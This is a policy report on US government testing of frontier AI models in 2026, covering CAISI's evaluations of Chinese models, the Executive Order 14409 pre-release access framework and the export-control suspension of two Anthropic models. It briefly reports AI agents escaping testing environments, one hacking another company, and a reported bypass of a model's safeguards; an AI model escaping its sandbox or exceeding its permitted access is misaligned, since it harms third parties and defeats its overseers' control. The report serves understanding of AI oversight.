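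CAISI (2026) applied the method to DeepSeek V4 Pro in a report of 1 May 2026. DeepSeek's model scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of DeepSeek's model. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier, and so estimated China's lag at about eight months.

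DeepSeek's own results had put its model level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only about two months old. The scores on individual benchmarks, in per cent, help to explain the disagreement:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software; non-public) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning; semi-private) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
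| SWE-Bench Verified (software; public) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science; public) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics; public) | 100 | 92 | 97 |

DeepSeek's model comes close to Opus 4.6 on the public tests of software and science and beats it in mathematics. It falls well behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks developers could not easily have included in training data. These two tests are better evidence of ability, because a model may already have seen the answers to a public test. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which counters the suspicion that it picked tests to make DeepSeek look weak.

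CAISI used much the same method to evaluate Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. On cyber tasks it performed similarly to Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, and none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. But it never refused when testers, without stating a malicious purpose, gave it ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software.

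### A joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested how useful Moonshot's Kimi K3 would be to a cyberattacker. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* appeared on 23 July. Moonshot had launched the model a week earlier and planned to release its weights by 27 July.

In one test, the institutes used 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Models had to turn each flaw into an attack. The most dangerous outcome lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never achieved it in 41 tries, while the most capable models achieved it 20 times on average.

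For the other test they simulated a small company's network, with about 20 machines and a 32-step path from first entry to full compromise. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the path. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole path in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent it from trying.

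The institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it a way in. They added that the simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route of attack. Moonshot could release the weights whatever the test showed, because neither institute had any power over the Beijing company.

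### Objections to the evaluations

Lutnick made CAISI's work easier to attack when he announced the first DeepSeek evaluation and said it showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted" and that American AI "dominates". The figures support a large gap in security and a smaller one in ability, but they do not show that every use of a Chinese model is dangerous. Companies that want an objective comparison have reason to distrust an agency when the secretary who oversees it promotes American products. Testing models for Communist Party narratives also has little to do with catastrophic risk, and it takes up the time of a very small staff.

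Yet the staff have published findings that did not suit him. In the May 2026 report, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in the 2025 results the American model had been cheaper.

Safeguards are also hard to compare fairly. CAISI tested American models with the outer filters that public users get, but ran Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models on its own servers, without any filters those companies add to their own services. CAISI acknowledged that tests through the companies' services might give different results. Its choice is still reasonable for security purposes, because an attacker can also download those models' weights and remove the trained refusals.

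Small changes in set-up also move the scores. Using Z.ai's recommended instructions raised the model's mathematics results by 5 to 10%. GLM-5.2 scored about 21% on the V8 test in CAISI's assessment and 24% in the joint report published six days later. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but most of the gaps that CAISI stressed are far larger. Summarising the comparison as a single lag of eight months is a harder problem, because the lag varies by ability. A government worried about cyberattack should give more weight to the four months that separated GLM-5.2 from an American model of similar hacking ability.

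### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026, administration officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed on 2 June, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relies on a *Wall Street Journal* report. CAISI was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

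The pause was incomplete at first. CAISI (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, and the joint report on Kimi K3 followed within a week. But in November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

An exact account of how a model breaks into a network could help attackers, and companies may share less if they expect to read about their unreleased models in a government report. But these reasons for secrecy do not justify withholding overall scores, and they apply even less to Chinese models that anyone can download. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, argued in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, that publishing findings helps other researchers and lets businesses avoid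 unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported the National Security Agency's new role in testing and wanted CAISI to work alongside it.

### Money and leadership

The centre receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, that budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Staff have also left. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which is unusual for a company whose models the centre tests.

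In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and the government confirmed his departure on 20 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has also served as acting director since then, and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

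In October the White House moved to take closer control of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

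ABC News cites the argument that proximity to the White House might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Proximity could also make test results more useful by getting them to policymakers quickly. But critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants nonpartisan experts in charge.

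The critics have the stronger argument, because Cairncross helped impose the pause on publishing and would now be among the officials supervising the centre's leaders. If a test embarrassed the administration or a favoured company, staff could tell the public only if he, or someone equally close to the president, agreed. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues more broadly that cuts to agencies, contradictory policies and openness to outside interests have weakened trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI.

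### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that the announcement came a week after he met the heads of the largest AI companies. The force's four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump has also made Clayton his "AI czar" to coordinate federal work on AI.

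Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, describes the force's task as coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and others. It has no budget and no authority from Congress. Its leaders hold power through their other jobs: Ferguson's commission can investigate companies, and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. But the force itself cannot order a company to do anything, and Trump could dissolve it at will.

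Ferguson's two roles conflict. His commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, over agents that escaped their testing environments. As a leader of the force, he is also supposed to coordinate with the companies. He was present when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk signed a one-page safety accord with Trump. The accord sets no deadlines or penalties, and Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", but the administration has not explained how it will check that the signatories keep their promises.

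### What a tester without powers can do

The case for keeping the centre voluntary is that companies will share more with it than with a regulator. Developers gave CAISI versions of their best models with the filters off, and they can discuss a weakness with its staff without fear that the same staff will fine them. A regulator would have to specify in advance what it wanted, and a company's lawyers would hand over only that. The FTC's investigation shows the danger, since AI companies will say less if they come to believe that what they tell federal testers may reach federal investigators. Budd's letter likewise describes NIST's experts as a trusted resource for developers.

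Speed is another advantage. The institute signed two agreements and completed two joint tests in the 15 months that the Biden administration spent on a reporting rule it never finished. It can also add tests for new dangers without rulemaking, which matters when models change every few months.

These arguments show that voluntary access can produce good information, but not that anyone will act on it. If the centre found a dangerous ability in an unreleased American model, its staff could tell the developer and other agencies, but the developer would decide whether to delay release while rivals prepared their models. A good result does not prove that a model is safe either, because testers have limited time and developers may change the model afterwards.

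The Associated Press draws a comparison with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. Publishing the results influences manufacturers even without a new rule, because buyers can see which cars did badly. The testing centre cannot set binding standards, so publication was its main way to put pressure on developers. It had used this mostly against Chinese companies. Without publication, it can only advise developers privately and inform officials who have powers it lacks.

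A testing centre that cannot compel developers to give it access can therefore still work well if it can publish, keep skilled staff and reach its own conclusions. By November 2026 the American centre had trouble with all three. A bill that the House Science Committee drafted in June would establish a similar centre by law. The power to compel access would be worth adding mainly as a reserve, for developers that refuse testing or withdraw from it. It need not harm relations with companies that cooperate, provided the government seldom uses it.

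In Executive Order 14409, Trump authorised the National Security Agency to decide which models are capable enough to need early government review, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Gizmodo summarised.

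## Early government access under Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration changed its policy on frontier models in the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which was much better at hacking than earlier models. Mondaq, which publishes commentary by law firms, names Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the catalyst for the shift, because such models could find serious software flaws and exploit them at scale without human direction. In early May, when the testing centre signed agreements with three more developers, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the shift as a sharp break with a policy that had put rapid innovation first.

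The same ability helps defenders, since a bank that learns of a flaw before attackers do has time to fix it. Executive Order 14409 is based on the idea that the government and selected defenders should get the strongest models before everyone else. In section 2, Trump told agencies to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defence. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, later named GOLD EAGLE, through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would coordinate the search for flaws and the release of patches.

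In May, the White House pulled an earlier version of the order after technology leaders had already assembled for the signing, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). Trump told reporters that he had postponed it because it might get in the way of the American lead over China, CBS News reported. That draft would have given the government 90 days with a model before release. The final version cut the period to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

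Trump signed the order on 2 June without a ceremony. Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who now works for a lobbying firm, called the shorter window "a minor win for the tech industry" in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He added that the government would still set the standard for which models count, which was one of the companies' complaints.

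### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 is the part of the order that concerns frontier models, and it takes up less than a page of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump cited no particular statute for it, only his general authority under the Constitution and the laws, so compliance with section 3 is voluntary for developers.

He gave the job to the Treasury Secretary and the directors of CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the military intelligence agency that breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The three had 60 days and had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of NIST, among others. Section 3 does not mention the testing centre.

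The agencies had to develop a classified process for measuring "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see the test or its own result.

The Director of the NSA makes the designation after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the head of CISA. The order's wording leaves unclear whether the Director decides the threshold, the status of each model, or both, but most commentators have taken it to cover the status of each model. A developer can ask the government about a model's status while the model is still in development.

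A developer can give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The period ends when those partners receive the model. News reports often give the end point as public release, but that comes later, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before then. The access must come with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and with safeguards against hackers and disloyal insiders.

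Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated purposes are to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, which suggests partners such as power companies, banks and makers of widely used software. The order sets out no other criteria and no procedure for organisations to apply or contest their exclusion.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so an agency cannot cite that section as its authority for blocking a release. The clause does not limit the government's powers under other laws. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market.

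### What a cyber test leaves out

Under Executive Order 14409, the only dangerous capability that can make a model a covered frontier model is the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The definition in Biden's order also covered weapons of mass destruction and the evasion of human control. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not qualify under Trump's order unless it was also highly capable of cyberattacks.

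The gap is narrower in practice. A general model that is excellent at finding software flaws usually reasons well about other subjects too, so a cyber threshold will probably catch most general models that are dangerous in other ways. Section 3 does not stop the government from testing for biological risk once it has access, and the testing centre already does so under its own agreements.

Cyber benchmarks could still miss two kinds of model. One is a specialised biological model trained on DNA or protein sequences, which may have no hacking ability. The Biden administration had set a much lower compute threshold for these models. The other is a model that tends to deceive its operators or work around their restrictions. A cyber benchmark can measure a model's ability to break out of a test environment, but not how likely it is to try.

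Focusing on cyber ability has advantages. It is easier to test than the other abilities, because a model either breaks into a target machine or does not, and the NSA has more expertise in it than any other agency. It was also the immediate concern of the officials who drafted the order. But because they wrote it into the definition, covering biology would take a new order or a broad reading of this one.

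### What is known of the framework

The agencies finished the federal access framework on time. The seven-page document, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", is dated 31 July 2026. The administration has not published it. Public information about it comes from people who attended White House briefings on 4 August, a few official remarks, and a list of documents that the government produced in a lawsuit.

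Accounts differ on how much the companies shaped it. Data Privacy and Security Insider, a legal blog, reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the three jointly submitted edits. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details on the morning of the briefings. Both accounts could be true if Semafor's sources meant the final version.

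The framework covers fewer models than the order's text suggests. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it applies to closed-source models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either of those criteria. It excludes open-weight models, and a clause provides that nothing in the framework restricts them after release. Nvidia sent staff to the briefings. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent advocate of open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before.

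The framework's strangest feature is that it leaves out open-weight models. Early access would be most useful for those models because a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them. The administration has a practical reason for the exclusion, because the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which would be very unlikely to give them to the NSA. But that does not explain why the framework should exclude American developers of open models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

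For a closed model, the review works roughly as follows. The developer hands over a version as close to the finished product as possible, because officials told companies they did not want early ones. The model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review, with no single agency in charge. During the 30 days, the developer's employees have only limited access.

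That last rule concerns a problem that release-based schemes usually miss. Companies use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before selling them, and Nolan points out that an unreleased model was involved when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another company. But the restriction applies only during the review, shortly before release, so it would never cover a model that a company kept entirely for its own use.

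The White House has not named the participants, and no public document shows that any company signed the framework. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those at the briefings. Nolan reports that Google also attended and that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. The safety accord that companies signed with Trump on 29 September, officially the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), is a separate document about how companies police themselves, not what they show the government. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that it commits companies to internal controls, an outside auditor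 and a board committee that reads both sets of reports.

The public also does not know who the trusted partners are. The government's list of documents includes 28 records, nearly all of them emails to AI companies, that identify partners cleared to use a covered model before release. Officials drew the names from confidential customer lists that the companies submitted. A developer's existing customers therefore have an advantage over a hospital or utility that buys from someone else. The records start on 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were approving partners while they were writing the rules.

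OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best-documented case of a staged release. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but on 26 June it previewed the model to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. The administration approved a wider release on 8 July, and the model came out the next day, 13 days after the preview. Google also let the government use its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before its release in July. Semafor reported that officials expected the framework to resemble these reviews.

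Neither the order nor any account of the framework describes what happens when reviewers find a model dangerous. Officials can tell the developer, ask for stronger safeguards, or suggest limiting access to trusted partners for longer. If the developer refuses, section 3 gives officials no authority to do more, and they would need to find it elsewhere in the law.

### The refusals to publish

On 3 August five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, asked for the administration's policy on limiting access to advanced models, as the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026) reports. In their letter, which Schiff's office published as *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they warned that a "black-box" process could drive customers in the United States and abroad to Chinese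 models. They also worried that American companies would overcorrect by making their models refuse too often, and mentioned a frontier model whose refusals had hampered the investigation of cyberattacks. MeriTalk quotes their conclusion that a rigorous and predictable process "requires a statutory framework".

The next day the White House told companies that it would not publish the framework. One unnamed official said that a document being unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators wrote again in October, this time about industry's influence on the text.

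Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. The White House science office then released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026) published extracts in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

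The government refused in a letter of 30 October, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all. It argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and also claimed exemptions for trade secrets, the privacy of presidential advice and information shared under the 2015 cybersecurity law. It identified a May draft of the executive order, which includes discussion with the Justice Department's legal advisers, as the record covering the framework's legal authority. No court had ruled on these claims by early November.

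The national security claim is the hardest to reconcile with what came before. The Act's national security exemption applies to classified information, but Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) points out that Trump ordered classification only for the benchmark. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) interprets the order similarly, though it counts the threshold as classified too. Either officials classified the framework later, or the official who spoke in August was wrong about its status.

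### Compared with the reporting duty of 2023

Techdirt's *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026) called Trump's plan roughly the same as the one Biden's officials drew up in 2023. Both are meant to warn the government about powerful models before the public gets them, but they work very differently.

| | Executive Order 14110, section 4.2 | Executive Order 14409, section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute, or ownership of a large cluster | Score on a classified test of cyber ability |
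| Timing | During planning and training | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| What the government gets | Written answers, including test results | Use of the model itself |
| Compulsion | Mandatory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Secrecy | Public rules, confidential answers | Classified test, unpublished rules, unnamed partners |
| Risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, evasion of human control | Cyberattack |
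| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Trump's trigger measures danger better than compute does, because it tests a model's ability directly, while compute is only a proxy for ability. Access to the model is also more useful to the government than a written report, because its testers can look for dangers that the developer missed.

Under Trump's framework, officials see a model when it is nearly ready for release, while under Biden's rule they would have learned of the planned training run months before the model existed. A serious problem found that late forces the developer to either miss its launch date or release the model with a hasty fix. Biden's rule also covered how companies protected their model weights from theft, whereas the known security terms of the new framework protect only the model under review.

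Mandatory rules matter most for the developers the government knows least about. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already sharing models with federal testers, so a voluntary scheme adds little for them beyond giving the NSA a formal role. Biden's rule would have applied even to a company that did not want to deal with the government.

### The argument over secrecy

The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. Attackers could learn from a published test which techniques the NSA considers most dangerous, and developers could tune their models to score just under the threshold. The tasks would also soon end up in training data. The names of trusted partners deserve some protection too, because each partner holds a powerful hacking tool that the public does not yet have, and thieves could use a list of names to choose targets. Companies also have ordinary commercial reasons for keeping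 customer lists private.

None of this applies strongly to the rules themselves. Knowing how long a review lasts, who conducts it, what a company must hand over and how officials choose partners would not help anyone carry out an attack. The 28 organisations that signed the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) helped to lead, took roughly this position. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions of the framework, but insisted that it publish the standards, requirements and structure. The signatories included groups that seldom agree on AI policy, such as the free-market Americans for Prosperity and R Street and the progressive Public Citizen and Center for American Progress.

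Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry that companies outside the briefings may not volunteer because they do not know what they would be agreeing to. Secrecy therefore undermines a scheme that depends on voluntary participation. Smaller companies also fear that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" models from companies inside the framework. Nolan notes that some smaller companies may instead benefit from being outside it, since they would face fewer delays. Fewer delays would be of little help to a developer that wants to sell to a bank or a federal agency.

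Writers on civil liberties worry about favouritism. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner imagines the government approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democratic one, without anybody finding out. He also fears that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says about politics in exchange for a smooth release. These cases are hypothetical, but they have some basis in the administration's treatment of Anthropic, which it was fighting in court over military uses of its models. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, makes the same point for Protect Democracy, whose lawyer Deana El-Mallawany calls the arrangement "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". Conner accepts that a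 government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but he wants disclosure, access to the courts and a possible override by Congress when it does.

Allied governments also do not know how the framework applies to them. Axios could not establish whether any of them would qualify as trusted partners (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all. Britain has the most at stake, because UK AISI had tested unreleased American models alongside the American centre.

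### The argument over voluntary terms

The White House defended the order's voluntary terms when Trump signed it, saying in a statement quoted in PBS's *Trump signs executive order* that it was not overseeing all new models, since that would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order "a step in the right direction" and praised it for being voluntary, but disliked its vague description of how models would be chosen for scrutiny.

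There are also practical arguments for making access voluntary. Trump had no clear statutory power to make companies hand over unreleased models, and an attempt to do so might have spent years in court. The agencies finished the framework in 60 days, whereas Biden's reporting rule never took effect. Developers also have reasons to take part, since a company whose new model helps criminals attack hospitals will face lawsuits and angry legislators, and will be in a better position if defenders had the model first.

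Critics on the right doubt that the terms are really voluntary. Adam Thierer of R Street, quoted by Nolan, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's rules. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order more neutrally as voluntary in form, with considerable institutional machinery behind it. A company that has seen the government pull a competitor's models from the market may well conclude that it had better cooperate.

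Safety groups make the opposite complaint, that the government asks for too little. In a 16 September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) joined the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and others in calling for binding federal standards and mandatory, independent audits. They acknowledged that voluntary agreements had given the government a better view of frontier development, but argued that such agreements cover only what companies allow. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, also objected to the secrecy, saying that the country could not regulate so important a technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

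The two complaints are compatible because they concern different companies. A leading developer that sells closed models to American customers and depends on federal goodwill faces real pressure to cooperate. The pressure is weak for a company that releases open weights, which the framework doesn't cover, and for one that keeps its strongest model for internal use and so has no launch to delay. A statute could cover both of these kinds of company. It could also give developers a published standard to meet and a court to appeal to when officials say they have failed, which the present arrangement lacks.

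## Export controls as a brake on model releases

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gives officials no power to stop a release. When the Commerce Department wanted to stop one in June 2026, it turned to export law, which restricts foreign access to sensitive American goods and know-how. The department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

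### How export law reaches a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences to export civilian products that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which tried to collect reports under Biden's order, applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover physical goods, software and "technology", which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. A company that exports without a required licence risks civil and criminal penalties.

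If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the regulations treat this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. The rule does not apply to colleagues who are American citizens or lawful permanent residents.

BIS can impose a licence requirement without writing a rule by sending an is-informed letter, a private notice to a company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese buyers who may be involved in weapons of mass destruction. Public restrictions often follow.

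Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that export law might control in a model:

- **The weights.** They are the technology itself, since anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But users of a commercial chatbot never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees.
- **The outputs.** If a model supplies information necessary to build a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks, the answer may itself be controlled technology.
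- **Access to the running model.** Export law has not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend it to remote access.

### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule. The rule tried to control model weights but dealt mostly with chips. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes its three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies, including Britain and Canada, could buy advanced chips almost freely. Most other countries faced caps, which they could raise by meeting security standards or reaching an agreement with Washington. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy none.

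The rule was also the first to restrict the export of model weights, and it did so for models above a compute threshold. Companies could not send these weights to the embargoed countries. Elsewhere abroad, only companies headquartered in the 18 allied countries could store them, and only in data centres that met strict standards for security and staff vetting. BIS exempted open-weight models because export law can do little to control files that anyone can download.

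Seven Republican senators urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in April 2025 to withdraw the rule. They argued that it burdened American companies and would push other countries towards "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes. On 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, which it called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", but it still had to publish a formal notice. In June 2026 the former official Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the administration was not enforcing the controls on models.

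When BIS scrapped the rule, it still treated models as a possible export problem. It warned in guidance that chips for training AI might need a licence if the exporter knew that the resulting model could be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in an embargoed country. But the guidance concerned chips, and for the next year no one in the administration publicly proposed requiring a licence to use a finished American model.

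### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Researchers then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of the report.

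Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the company had refused to either fix what he described as a grave weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method of exploiting the weakness was narrow, and that other public models could do the same things without it.

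Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

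The letter did not bar Anthropic from serving Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and the requirement had already taken effect. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Older models stayed available.

On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Commerce Secretary Lutnick 12 questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other public models had the same abilities, what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted, and who would decide. They requested answers by 26 June.

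On that day Lutnick allowed a partial return of Mythos, reasoning that Anthropic had addressed the risks (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos*, the new letter dropped the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The exemption for Anthropic's staff removed an odd effect of the original letter, which had barred some of the people who might have fixed the problem from using the model.

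Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, though it also stops more harmless programming requests. The company made four commitments:

- to give government testers expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards;
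- to tell officials quickly about significant ways around its safeguards, and to share its fixes so that officials can test them;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work with the government and other developers towards a shared voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic presented these as partly existing practice and partly new proposals, and no law makes them binding. The company also reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre had examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had led the department to act.

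### GPT-5.6 and later releases

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partially returned. The company shared its partners' names with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limits "bad news", and OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Officials cleared a broad release in July.

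The government made a request to OpenAI before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and its delay lasted 13 days. Anthropic declined a request, and the government issued it an order three days after its launch, so the public lost a model it was already using.

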